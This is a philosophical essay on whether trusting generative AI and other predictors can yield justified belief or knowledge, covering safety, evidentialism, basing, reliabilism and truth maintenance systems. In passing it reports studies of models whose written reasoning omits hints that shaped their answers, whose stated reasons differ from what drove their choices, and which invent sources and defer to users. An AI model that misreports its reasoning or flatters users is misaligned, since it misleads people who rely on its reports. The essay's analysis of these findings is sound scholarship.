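Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that trusting generative AI can't give anyone knowledge, even if its answers are nearly always right. His argument depends on safety, the requirement that a belief formed in this way could not easily have been false. He compares generative AI to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. The parachute is reliable in that it usually works, but nobody should trust it. By contrast, a lottery player can know he has lost after reading the result in a respected newspaper, because the paper takes care to print the right numbers.

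Pritchard thinks generative AI is like the parachute because it is indifferent to truth. An expert who makes a mistake was at least trying to be accurate, and a liar tends to stick to the lie, but a language model that has invented a source usually withdraws it as soon as the user objects. He concludes that accuracy was never essential to the system's standard for a good answer. It usually produces truths because it imitates people who do, but it could easily produce a falsehood instead. He also points out that a model can misdescribe an image after changes no human eye could detect.

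This evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers usually find such images by searching for a change that causes an error, so the images don't show that errors could easily happen with ordinary photographs. A model may back down only because training rewarded agreeing with the user. The way tests are scored could also explain invented answers without assuming a general indifference to truth. If developers reward guessing, models will guess where they lack the facts, but their answers could still be firmly connected to the facts where they have them.

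The argument also treats all of a model's answers alike. If a model gives Einstein's birthday correctly however the user words the question, that answer could not easily have been false, unlike the answer about the obscure birthday. Pritchard might reply that a user who simply trusts the model bases both beliefs on the model's output, and that this basis easily leads to error. But he doesn't judge newspapers this way. He appeals to the care a newspaper takes over its lottery results in particular, so it can be a safe source of those results even if its gossip column is full of mistakes. By the same standard, a model's answers about famous people shouldn't count as unsafe because it makes up birthdays for everyone else.

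Readers can tell the lottery results from the gossip, but a model's answers all look alike. Vandenburgh suggests that we shouldn't trust a person who says what he knows 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%. A user who can't tell which questions the model answers reliably is in a similar position to that person's listeners. But users often can tell. Most people would realise, for example, that Einstein's birthday is widely published and their neighbour's isn't. Someone who trusts the model only on well-documented matters, because they are well documented, has a better basis for trust than someone who trusts it on everything.

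How widely this defence applies depends on whether models answer easy questions consistently. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam checks whether models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 92.4%. If a model answers a simple question correctly 99 times out of 100 and varies at random, it could easily have been wrong on any occasion, just as any lottery ticket could easily have won. Pritchard's description fits such questions well, but not the much larger group that the leading model answered correctly every time. Even for that group, a run of correct answers can't rule out a rare failure.

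Pritchard's conclusion is about knowledge, and safety doesn't seem necessary for justification, as the case of the hallucinated red wall suggested. Vandenburgh accepts that a reliable classifier may give its users justified beliefs without giving them knowledge. But by Martin Smith's principle, a justified belief must at least be a candidate for knowledge, so if trusting a model could never produce knowledge, beliefs based on that trust wouldn't be justified either. If some of the model's answers are safe, the principle allows justified beliefs based on those answers.

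### Search, checking and abstention

Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge by using generative AI if they also have independent support for its output. If a model cites a document for a date, a user who opens the document and finds the date there relies on the document. If a separate program has checked a model's proof step by step, the user relies on that program, and how the model produced the proof hardly matters.

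The case is less clear when a model searches for documents and the user trusts its answer without opening them. Search shortens the chain, because the answer now depends on a text in the model's input instead of traces of text in its parameters. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to misreport a document it has been given, since it could compare its answer with the text. But Kalai and colleagues warn that if the search finds nothing useful, a model rewarded for guessing will still guess. The document may also be wrong. An answer based on search can therefore be safe when the source is good and the model reports it faithfully, but searching alone doesn't make it safe.

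Abstention could change the verdict without outside help. A model that declined whenever its training had left it without the relevant fact would be safe to trust on the questions it did answer, however few they were. Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that developers can partly achieve this. But the model's refusals have to depend on whether it has the information that the answer requires. If it declined questions at random, it would give fewer wrong answers, but the answers it did give would be no safer than before.

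## Does justification require evidence that the predictor has and uses?

A model that answers only when it has the relevant information does roughly what evidentialists think every believer should do. According to the standard statement of their theory, in Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985), an attitude towards a claim $p$ is justified for a person $S$ at a time $t$ if and only if it fits the evidence that $S$ has at $t$. The attitude can be belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement. For example, nobody's evidence favours an even number of ducks in the world over an odd number, so the only attitude that fits is suspension of judgement.

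The condition doesn't depend on how the belief arose or how often such beliefs are true. So Renée, whose experiences come from a demon but are just like ours, is as justified as anyone else. Norman the clairvoyant isn't justified, because nothing he has experienced supports his hunch about the president. Feldman and Conee add that even if he seemed to see the president in New York, he would have no background evidence that his visions are usually accurate, whereas ordinary perceivers have plenty of evidence that things are usually as they look.

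### From having evidence to using it

The 1985 condition describes propositional justification, and it requires that the believer have the evidence. A letter that proves a suspect's innocence doesn't justify a detective in believing him innocent while it lies unopened in a drawer. Doxastic justification also requires that the believer base the belief on the evidence. Suppose Alfred is justified in believing $p$, and in believing that if $p$ then $q$, but he believes $q$ only because he likes the sound of the sentence. Feldman and Conee hold that believing $q$ is justified for Alfred, since it fits his evidence, but that his belief isn't "well-founded", their term for doxastic justification.

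A well-founded belief must be justified in the original sense, and the believer must base it on evidence that he has and that supports it. No larger body of his evidence that includes this evidence may fail to support the belief. Comesaña explains why in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* with the example of someone who believes that Fred is over nine because Fred has grey hair. If the believer also knows that Fred has a condition that can turn a child's hair grey, the hair is no longer enough to support the belief. If he knows that Fred goes to college too, his total evidence supports the belief again, but a belief based on the hair alone is still not well-founded.

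A language model could be in Alfred's position. Its initial training rewards it for continuing text as people would, so it could have excellent evidence for an answer in its input and still give that answer only because the words often occur together.

### Must a believer be able to give reasons?

The philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom set a stricter requirement. Sellars argued in 1956 that to describe someone as knowing something is to place them in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable about red things as a person is, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as a reason to conclude that the thing is coloured or to deny that it is green. Brandom thinks that connections like these give a claim its content, so he concludes that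 the parrot hasn't claimed anything.

The tumour classifier fails this test. It can output "malignant", but it can't conclude that the patient needs treatment or respond to a doctor who doubts the result. A language model can do both in words. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports the philosopher Sambrotta's argument that language models still don't enter the space of reasons, because they follow statistical patterns and not norms of inference. This argument is hard to assess without a way to tell the two apart, since a good enough pattern would match the norm in every case. One difference might be whether the reasons a model gives affect its conclusions.

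Reliabilists reply that the demand excludes too many believers. A dog that hears its owner's car seems to have a justified belief that she is home, and an infant can see that there is a cup on the table, but neither can defend these beliefs. Followers of Sellars can say that the dog and the infant only have reliable responses, which fall short of belief, but then children would have no justified beliefs until they learned to argue. Brandom himself allows that a reliable expert may know things she can't justify, provided that she takes part in giving and asking for reasons in general.

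Ernest Sosa offers a compromise by distinguishing animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge requires only a reliable method of forming beliefs, whereas reflective knowledge also requires some grasp of why that method can be trusted. On this view, the dog has animal knowledge but not reflective knowledge.

Evidentialists don't need the stricter demand either. A child who sees a book has evidence that it is a book, partly from her experience and partly from adults who taught her what books look like, even if she couldn't explain any of this. Requiring her to appreciate how her evidence supports her belief would also start a regress, as Comesaña points out. Her appreciation would help only if it were justified too. If it had to be justified by more evidence, she would have to appreciate how that evidence supported it, and so on. At some point, evidence must justify a belief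 without the believer having any view about how it does so. It therefore seems too strict to require that believers be able to give reasons for every justified belief, though it may be reasonable to expect this of a doctor or a scientist.

### What evidence could a predictor have?

Feldman and Conee hold that evidence consists of mental states, mainly experiences and beliefs. Even if we grant the tumour classifier something like beliefs, few people would think it has conscious experiences. If evidence has to start from such experiences, the classifier has no evidence.

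In *Toward a Synthesis of Reliabilism and Evidentialism?*, Goldman describes an example from Jack Lyons in which some blind people can detect walls and chairs without any conscious sensation of them. They tend to think they feel the obstacles through the skin of the face, but they are hearing faint echoes. Lyons considers their beliefs justified, and concludes that perceptual beliefs don't need conscious experience as evidence.

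Goldman suggests that something is evidence for a claim when it is a reliable sign that the claim is true. This avoids defining evidence as whatever justifies belief, which would make evidentialism circular, but it also means that a great many things are evidence. For example, the height of the mercury in a thermometer is evidence of the temperature. It is more useful to ask what it takes for a system to *have* such evidence.

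The evidence should at least be present when the system forms its belief, and the system should be able to use it. An old puzzle about a speckled hen shows why presence isn't enough. Someone glances at a hen with 43 visible speckles. In a sense they experience all 43, but nobody can count that many at a glance, so believing there are exactly 43 would be a guess.

The obvious candidate for the tumour classifier's evidence is its input, the nine measurements. They are present when it produces its output, and changing them can change the output. But a measurement supports "malignant" only together with something that links it to cancer. Comesaña imagines a person who knows nothing about trees and sees that a leaf has a certain shape. She bases her credence that the leaf came from an oak on its shape, and by chance her credence exactly matches the proportion of leaves with that shape that come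 from oaks. Her credence is accurate and based on what she sees, but it isn't justified, because she has no idea how the shape relates to oaks.

On Feldman and Conee's definition, evidence has to be in the believer's possession at the time, so the training data can't supply the missing link. If the diagnoses of the 456 training samples had been different, the classifier's weights would have been different too. The samples caused the classifier to respond as it does, much as a forgotten lesson can leave someone with a belief. But the classifier doesn't have those samples when it assesses a new patient, and its developers could delete them the day after training without changing any of its outputs.

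The system's internal states are present when it makes a prediction, and they cause that prediction. They include the parameters, which stay fixed after training, and temporary values that the system computes for each input. Suppose one temporary value in an image classifier reliably rises when the picture shows irregular cells. On Goldman's conception, that value is evidence of irregular cells, and it is available to every later step of the calculation.

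The parameters seem more like a skill than evidence. Goldman discusses an expert and a novice who both correctly identify the species of a bird they see. Only the expert is justified, and Feldman attributes this to her training. Goldman agrees, but thinks the training matters because it made her judgements reliable. An evidentialist could answer that she has stored beliefs about what the species looks like, which are part of her evidence. It's unclear whether a predictor is better described as having a skill or stored beliefs. In the simple medical formula, the positive weight on clump thickness is about as close as a number can get to a belief that thick clumps make cancer more likely. In a network with billions of parameters, it would be hard to find one that corresponded to a belief like this.

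The best candidate for evidence that a language model has is the text in its input. A document contains statements, is present when the model answers, and can be quoted. But a model can't always use a document in its input. Gu and colleagues' small models still got many questions wrong when given a passage that contained the answer. Those answers may have been available to the models only in the way that the 43 speckles are available to someone who glances at the hen. A more capable model might use the same passage without difficulty, so what evidence a model has depends on the model as well as the text.

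### Training text as testimony

People learn most of what they know about Einstein from other people's words, and language models learn from many of the same words. If testimony gives people evidence, perhaps training text gives models evidence too. Feldman and Conee count what adults tell a child as part of her evidence, but they add that she typically has reason to trust those adults. It's hard to find anything in a model's initial training that corresponds to this trust, because the same procedure adjusts the parameters whether the text is an encyclopaedia entry, a novel or a lie.

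The procedure may still leave the model with some ability to tell sources apart. To predict text well, a model has to distinguish a reference work from a gossip column, and later training can teach it to prefer claims found in reference works. But a model can recognise a source's style without having a reason to think the source accurate, and it has to answer without the documents. The comparison with testimony works best for the famous fact, which appears in thousands of texts, some of them carefully written, and works badly for the obscure birthday, which may have appeared in one obituary or nowhere.

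Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models can reliably pass on justified information without having the justification themselves. The argument starts from human knowledge. A person who has followed the proof that transfinite numbers exist understands why the conclusion is true. People have time to do this for only a fraction of their beliefs, so they depend on others for the rest. Structural engineers use equations that other people derived, and commuters rely on the engineers when they cross a bridge. Hila thinks beliefs formed this way are justified as long as people understand the reasons in their own field and keep checking how reliable their other sources are.

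According to Hila, language models can't consult the reasons why their information is well founded, and they can't assess evidence about the world. Hila thinks they have at most something like Sosa's animal knowledge, and that they transmit conclusions people have already justified.

This account fits the answer about Einstein's birthday well. But Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model can make things up even when its training text contains no errors, so it is too generous to say, as Hila does, that a model performs as well as the data it learned from. The account is also too harsh in some cases. If a model writes a new proof and a separate program confirms every step, the model has done more than pass on what people had already established.

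The claim that models can't consult their reasons is also less certain than it seems. A model asked about transfinite numbers can write out the standard proof. If it still lacks a mathematician's reflective justification, that may be because its answer doesn't come from the proof it writes. Whether it does is a question about basing, which researchers can investigate.

### Do a model's stated reasons drive its answers?

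Philosophers disagree about what basing is, and Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes two main accounts. On one, a belief is based on evidence when the believer has a further belief that connects the two. On the other, a belief is based on evidence when the evidence causes it. Causation isn't enough, because the facts of the case also helped cause the juror's belief, even though the juror relied on tea leaves. Still, if a stated reason has no influence on an answer, the answer isn't based on it, and an experiment can test for that influence.

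Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested language models on simple choices. In one set of problems, a model had to choose between two drugs and name the attribute that had mattered most. Each drug was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking it, and each was better than the other in at least one respect. Two other sets of problems had the same structure but concerned public policies and software. They tested four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning.

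For each model and topic, they used the choices on 400 problems to fit a formula:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \beta_3 d_3 + \beta_4 d_4$$

Here $d_1$ is the difference between options A and B on the first attribute, and $\beta_1$ is the weight on that attribute implied by the model's choices. The inferred main reason is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice. On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the model named the inferred main reason only 61.0% of the time.

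The second figure understates how well the models report their reasons. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its main reason favours the option the model rejected, so a sensible stated reason can't match it. Other mismatches come from near ties. When Freedman and Toni considered only the attributes' support for the chosen option, the stated reason differed from the inferred one in 42% of the closest quarter of cases, but in only 11% of the quarter where one attribute was furthest ahead. The models didn't name reasons at random, either. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models gave symmetry as their main reason in only about 0.3% of cases.

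The most direct evidence about basing comes from 314 cases where the stated and inferred reasons differed. Deleting the inferred reason from the problem changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the stated reason. Even the 36% may overstate the stated reason's influence, because across the whole experiment, two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time when the researchers changed only the order and labels or asked again.

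Extended reasoning seems to help some models report their reasons. It improved the match between stated and inferred reasons on all three topics for three of the four model families. For GPT-5-nano, the average match rose from about 48% to nearly 64%. Ministral's average match fell, but its reasoning version was a separately trained model.

Chacón Sartori's study tested whether a model's explanations are true, which is a different matter. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make small programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them. In the other, it adjusted the training settings of a small image-recognition network. In each of ten rounds, it looked at performance measurements, explained the problem, chose a change and saw the result. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted.

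| Task | Changes that improved performance | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a network | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model tried to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the network task, the model correctly attributed unstable training to a change of method, but its fix made the results worse. The percentages for the tasks are rough because a measurement can change as predicted by coincidence. Chacón Sartori allows for an error of 10 to 15 points, but the difference between the tasks is much larger.

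Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's actions aren't based on its explanations, but this doesn't follow, because an action can be based on a false explanation. People once drained marshes because they believed bad air caused malaria. Draining the marshes helped, and that belief was their reason for doing it, even though it was wrong. The study does show that a successful action is poor evidence that the explanation given with it is true. To find out whether the action depended on the explanation, a researcher would have to change the explanation and see whether the model acted differently.

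Researchers can more easily test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later models may behave differently, but the written reasoning of these two often left out part of why they had answered as they did.

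People misreport their reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

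A belief's justification is better judged by its actual basis than by the reason the believer reports. If misreporting a reason were enough to make a belief unjustified, many ordinary human beliefs would be unjustified. The shoppers' judgements had a bad basis because an item's position has nothing to do with its quality. A model that chooses a drug for its safety but gives efficacy as the reason has misdescribed its choice, but safety is still a good reason. An unmentioned hint can also be a good reason. Some of the hints were a professor's opinion about the answer, which is reasonable evidence. Others gave away the answer in ways unrelated to the subject, such as a visual pattern in the examples.

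### Theories that require both evidence and reliability

These findings suggest that a good theory should consider both what a belief is based on and how well that basis indicates the truth. Comesaña (2009), in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, combines the two in a view he calls evidentialist reliabilism. On this view, a belief in $p$ is justified, unless something else counts against it, if the believer has evidence $e$, bases the belief on $e$, and believing $p$ on the basis of $e$ is a reliable type of process. Any beliefs included in $e$ must also be justified. This offers an answer to the generality problem, because the evidence determines which process to measure. For the man looking at the maple tree, the process is believing that it is a maple on the basis of his visual experience.

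Comesaña also offers a way to separate Adler's widget inspectors. Smith's evidence is that one widget in a thousand is defective, and this is equally true whether the widget in front of him is good or bad. Jones's evidence is that the detector reads "OK". One measure of how well such evidence discriminates is the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(e \mid \text{widget is OK})}{P(e \mid \text{widget is defective})}$$

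The ratio is 1 for Smith and $0.997/0.003$, or about 332, for Jones. If justification requires a ratio clearly above 1, Smith isn't justified, however rare defects are. The constant guesser fails for the same reason.

But a high ratio can't be enough for justification. When the detector reads "defective", the ratio in favour of a defect is also about 332, but most of the widgets Jones rejects are fine, as we saw earlier. A reliabilist who uses this measure should also require the belief to be probably true.

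The tumour classifier can meet both requirements. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of malignant samples and 95% of benign ones. The likelihood ratio for "malignant" is then 19, and given the proportion of malignant cases in the breast samples, about 91% of its "malignant" verdicts are correct. If the disease were very rare, the ratio would be the same, but most "malignant" verdicts would be wrong.

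In his later paper, Comesaña rejected this kind of theory because of cases like the leaf. A leaf's shape can be a reliable sign of an oak without justifying the belief that it came from one, if the person hasn't learned the connection. He now measures support by "evidential probability", meaning how far the evidence makes a belief reasonable, regardless of which regularities hold in the world. This handles the leaf case, but it no longer explains justification in terms of something simpler, as reliabilists hoped to do.

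A clump-thickness score of 8 makes it reasonable to believe that a patient has cancer only if one also has evidence that thick clumps are associated with cancer. The classifier was trained on such evidence but no longer has it. On Comesaña's later view, the classifier's verdict could be justified only if its weights count as something it has learned and still has.

Goldman proposes that full justification requires both fit with the evidence and a reliable process. In his example, Shirley and Madeleine have the same evidence for a hypothesis, and it supports a credence of 0.45. Madeleine works this out, while Shirley makes a wild guess and happens to pick the same number. Both credences fit the evidence, but only Madeleine's comes from a good process. If the measurements count as the classifier's evidence, its verdict seems to meet both requirements, because the measurements make cancer probable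 and testing gives reason to think the process is reliable.

Goldman's approach seems more plausible than Comesaña's for this case. The person looking at the leaf lacks justification because she picked the right number by luck, whereas training on diagnosed samples made the classifier's numbers match the frequencies. An evidentialist can still object that a history of good training isn't evidence, and that the classifier has no evidence that would answer a doubt about whether its measurements indicate cancer.

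The open source case satisfies the hybrid theories more easily. The document is in the model's input and supports the answer, and a researcher can check whether the answer depends on it by changing the date in the document. If the model still gives Einstein's real birthday, it was probably relying on its parameters. The model would then have had evidence for its original answer without basing the answer on it.

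Ignoring a document can also make an answer unjustified. Goldman describes Sidney, who read a forecast of sunshine in the morning paper and still believes that it is sunny while walking through a rainstorm. Even if the forecast comes from a reliable source, the rain makes his belief unjustified because it is evidence he has, although he doesn't use it in forming the belief. A model is in a similar position if it gives a date from its parameters when a trustworthy document in its input, which it is able to use, gives a different one.

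A program that checks a model's proof can give the model evidence for its answer only if it returns the result before the model answers. If the result comes later, it gives the user evidence that the model didn't have when it answered. In the first case, researchers could test whether the model uses the result by sometimes telling it that a valid proof has failed.

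## Must a believer keep a record of its reasons?

If a model learns that a proof has failed, it should give up the conclusion and anything it inferred from that conclusion. To do this, it seems to need to know which of its conclusions depend on which others. A justification record is a stored and updated account of what each belief is based on. AI researchers were building such records into programs in the 1970s. The best-known example is Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979.

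### How a truth maintenance system works

A truth maintenance system works alongside a program that does the reasoning. The program draws inferences, and the system stores them and works out which statements the program should currently accept. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes a simplified version with two kinds of element, nodes and justifications. A node usually stands for a statement. A justification has the form

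$$(I, O, c)$$

where $I$ and $O$ are lists of nodes and $c$ is a single node. It means that the program should accept $c$ if it accepts everything in $I$ and nothing in $O$. The system labels accepted nodes "in" and all others "out". A node can be out without being false, because "out" only means that the program has no adequate reason to accept it.

The list $O$ lets the program make assumptions. For example, if it is researching Clara Lindt, an invented politician, it can assume that her obituary is accurate as long as the node "the obituary is unreliable" stays out. Suppose the newspaper then withdraws the obituary.

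| Node | Support | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The obituary gives her birth date as 3 October 1920 | Premise | in | in |
| The obituary is accurate | Assumed unless "the obituary is unreliable" is in | in | out |
| She was born on 3 October 1920 | The two nodes above | in | out |
| She took office on 1 May 1950 | Premise | in | in |
| She was 29 when she took office | Her birth date and the date she took office | in | out |
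| A court confirmed that she was over 25 when she took office | Premise | in | in |
| She was over 25 when she took office | Either her age of 29 or the court's ruling | in | in |

When the program adds the node "the obituary is unreliable", it retracts the assumption that the obituary is accurate, along with the birth date and age that depend on it. It keeps the belief that she was over 25 because the court's ruling independently supports it.

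Every node labeled "in" must also have a non-circular argument. The program might have used Lindt's age and the date she took office to estimate her date of birth. Without the obituary, the age and the date of birth would support only each other, so the system would label both "out".

Suppose instead that the newspaper never withdraws the obituary, but the program finds a school register that gives Lindt's birth date as 3 October 1922. The system doesn't interpret the sentences its nodes stand for, so the program has to mark the two dates as contradictory. Dependency-directed backtracking then follows the justifications back from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it, which are that the obituary is accurate and that the register is accurate. The procedure chooses one assumption and defeats it, for instance by adding a justification for "the obituary is unreliable". The record narrows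 the possible sources of the error to two documents but doesn't show which is wrong. If the contradiction rested only on premises, Doyle's system would leave it in place.

de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed the need to choose. His system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. "She was 29" would have the label {obituary accurate}, and "she was 27" would have the label {register accurate}. The system records that these two assumptions can't both hold, but it keeps both lines of reasoning and can compare them. De Kleer wanted this for troubleshooting electronic circuits, where a program assumes that each component works, predicts the measurements, and uses the contradictions to locate the fault. It has to consider several incompatible possibilities at once.

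Records also save work. In one of de Kleer's puzzles, three variables can each be 0 or 1, and every trial requires slow calculations. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which returns to the most recent choice after a failure, takes 14. A program that stores every result with what it depends on needs 6, because it never repeats a calculation.

### The case against keeping track

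The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people don't keep a record of their reasons for their beliefs, and shouldn't. He opposed what he called the foundations theory, which, according to Feldman's (1989) review of the book, requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to abandon any belief for which they no longer have an adequate one. Since people forget most of their justifications, they would have to abandon most of their beliefs. Harman thought that trying to remember their justifications would fill people's minds with useless information. This fits his more general principle that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities" (quoted in Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022, *In Defense of Clutter*).

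Harman preferred a coherence theory, on which a person may keep a belief until she positively believes that her reasons for it are no good. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors added that people rarely have to withdraw a justification, so keeping track of them all takes far more effort than it is worth.

Harman's psychological evidence came from experiments on what happens when people learn that the basis of a belief was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then received a false score. According to *Belief Perseverance*, a page on the persuasion website Changing Minds, the experimenters told a third of the participants that they had got 10 out of 25 right, a third 17, and a third 24. Afterwards the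 experimenters explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and assigned them at random.

The participants understood and accepted the explanation, but the false scores still influenced how they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do in future. In the second experiment, observers watched and heard everything, including the explanation, and their impressions of the participants persisted too. Ross and his colleagues also tried a fuller debriefing that described how such impressions tend to outlast their evidence, and this generally removed participants' mistaken views of themselves.

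Harman took experiments like this to show that people don't keep track of what their beliefs rest on. But forgetting is unlikely here, since the participants had just received the scores and been told exactly what was wrong with them. A participant with a high score might have thought of other occasions when she had understood people well, and these memories would still seem to support her belief after the score was discredited. If so, a truth maintenance system would also keep the belief, just as it keeps the belief that Lindt was over 25. Her mistake would be in how she selected the memories, and the success of the fuller debriefing suggests that people can correct it without a better record.

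It also doesn't follow that the participants were rational to keep their beliefs. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that they were irrational even by Harman's standard, because the debriefing gave them positive grounds to think that their reasons were no good. This seems right. Harman's own example is Karen, who draws conclusions about her talents from an aptitude test and is later told that the results weren't hers. If Karen distrusts the correction, it may be reasonable for her to keep her conclusions, but participants who accepted what the experimenters told them can't use this defence.

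### Doyle's reply

Doyle accepts that truth maintenance systems are poor models of human psychology, but says that their purpose was to be useful. He also separates recording reasons from requiring them. A program can store its justifications and consult them only when that is convenient, and a later system that he built with Michael Wellman does this. A program can even follow Harman's advice by giving every belief $\alpha$ the justification

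$$(\{\}, \{\text{“}\alpha\text{ has been directly challenged”}\}, \alpha)$$

so that each belief stays in until something counts against it.

Doyle's answer to the argument from cost is more technical. Gärdenfors proposed guiding belief revision by "epistemic entrenchment", an ordering of beliefs by how reluctant the believer should be to give them up. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then withdraws the belief about the rain. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat, the right ordering leads them to give up the belief about the hat too. The ordering therefore contains information about which beliefs depend on which, even though nobody has listed the reasons.

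But then someone has to update the ordering whenever the reasons change. Doyle argues that if the ordering captures everything in the reasons, revising beliefs with it must take about as much computation as using the reasons directly. When no justification has anything in its list $O$, the time needed to update a truth maintenance system is, at worst, proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs. Revising beliefs with an entrenchment ordering can take exponential time, even if the ordering stays fixed. Doyle admits that he has no precise analysis of how much computation it takes to update an ordering. His argument is also about computers, and the demands on a person's memory may be quite different.

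*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Choosing between them then looks more like deciding what to store than deciding what makes a revision rational. Some philosophers still think, as *Belief Revision* contends, that a theory of revision has to appeal to the arguments that support the beliefs.

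The claim that a believer needs a record of its reasons could mean that it needs one to have beliefs, to have justified beliefs, or to revise its beliefs in an orderly way. Harman's argument counts strongly against the first two versions, but Doyle mostly defends the third.

### Belief without a record

The claim that belief itself requires a record of its reasons is the easiest to reject. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun, and few can remember who told them. They still say it and rely on it, and they would be surprised to learn it was false, so they did not stop believing it when they forgot the source.

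Some philosophers defend the weaker requirement that a state is a belief only if the subject can revise it in response to evidence. A person who can't revise it may be imagining or supposing something rather than believing it. But people can revise a belief without remembering where it came from. Someone who has forgotten how she learned that a shop closes at six can still change her mind when she finds it open at seven.

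### Forgotten evidence

In 1999 Alvin Goldman described Sally, who read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her and has since forgotten where she read it. She still seems justified in believing it. Goldman used the case against theories on which justification depends only on a person's present mental states. If the article was her only evidence, and she no longer has it in any form, evidentialism seems to imply that her belief is now unjustified.

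Evidentialists reply that Sally has other evidence. She may recall the claim vividly and feel confident, and she knows that her memory is generally good. Feldman gives the example of his belief in 1989 that Mario Cuomo was the governor of New York. He had forgotten his original justification, but he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had recently corrected him. But if he believed, without a forecast or any such general grounds, that it would be sunny for next Sunday's family picnic, his belief would be unjustified. Harman's principle seems too lenient here, because it would let him keep the belief until he had a reason to think its basis was bad.

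Goldman's answer relies on the version in which Sally read the story in an untrustworthy tabloid. Since she can't now tell the difference, on the evidentialists' account her belief is just as well justified. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, accept this but hold that her belief isn't knowledge.

McGrath, in *The justification of memory beliefs*, softens the disagreement by distinguishing a belief's historical justification, which depends on how the person came by it, from her justification for retaining it. The Sally who read the tabloid has a belief with a bad history, but she has no way to discover this, so it may be reasonable for her to retain it.

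Another approach is to let past evidence count. Frise (2016), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, describes the widely held view that a justified belief kept in memory remains justified unless something counts against it, but argues that this view is either false or poorly supported. Barnett, in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, points out that even internalists can accept that the past matters, since past mental states are also internal to the believer.

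In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz defends keeping beliefs that one's earlier evidence supported, even when one's present evidence no longer does. He argues that if people whose evidence gets worse over time adjusted their beliefs to match, they could foresee that their beliefs would become less accurate, and they would be willing to accept a series of bets that together guaranteed a loss.

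If past evidence can justify a present belief, that could help the tumour classifier, which keeps its weights but no longer has the samples that produced them. But memory can preserve a justification only if there was one to begin with. It's unclear whether the classifier ever held a belief about clump thickness on the basis of those samples, since a separate procedure used the diagnoses to adjust its weights. Reliabilists avoid this difficulty because they require only that the process that set the weights was a good one.

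These theories disagree about Sally, but none of them requires her to have a list of sources. A justified belief may need present support or a good history, and her belief can have either without a record.

### What orderly revision needs

A record matters more when a source turns out to be unreliable. Suppose Sally believes 200 claims about health that she read in one newspaper. The newspaper then announces that one of its reporters invented the claims in five stories. Those five claims are false, and the other 195 are true. If Sally remembers who wrote what, she can give up the five and keep the rest. If she doesn't, the best she can do is lower her confidence in each claim to 195/200, or 97.5%.

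Her confidence is then perfectly calibrated, but it's the same for invented claims as for true ones, like the forecast of a 30% chance of rain every day. She is arguably still justified in being 97.5% confident of each claim, but she can no longer correct only the beliefs that need correcting.

She doesn't need to memorize the record, though. She could search the newspaper's archive for the reporter's name, or look for independent evidence about each claim. Gärdenfors's ordering is another way to keep some of the information. A believer therefore needs access to information about which beliefs depend on which to revise them in an orderly way, but that information can be implicit, incomplete or stored elsewhere. Storing it is more useful when sources fail more often.

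### Editing a fact in a language model

A language model's parameters include no list of sources, and its developers can't simply subtract what it learned from one document. In its simplest form, training changes the parameters $\theta$ in many small steps:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(\theta_{t-1})$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the steps, and $g_t$ is the adjustment calculated from the text used at step $t$ and the parameters at that point. Suppose Lindt's obituary was in the text at step 1,000. Removing that step's adjustment from the sum wouldn't give the same model as training without the obituary, because every later adjustment would have been slightly different. The only sure way to remove the obituary's influence is to train the model again without it.

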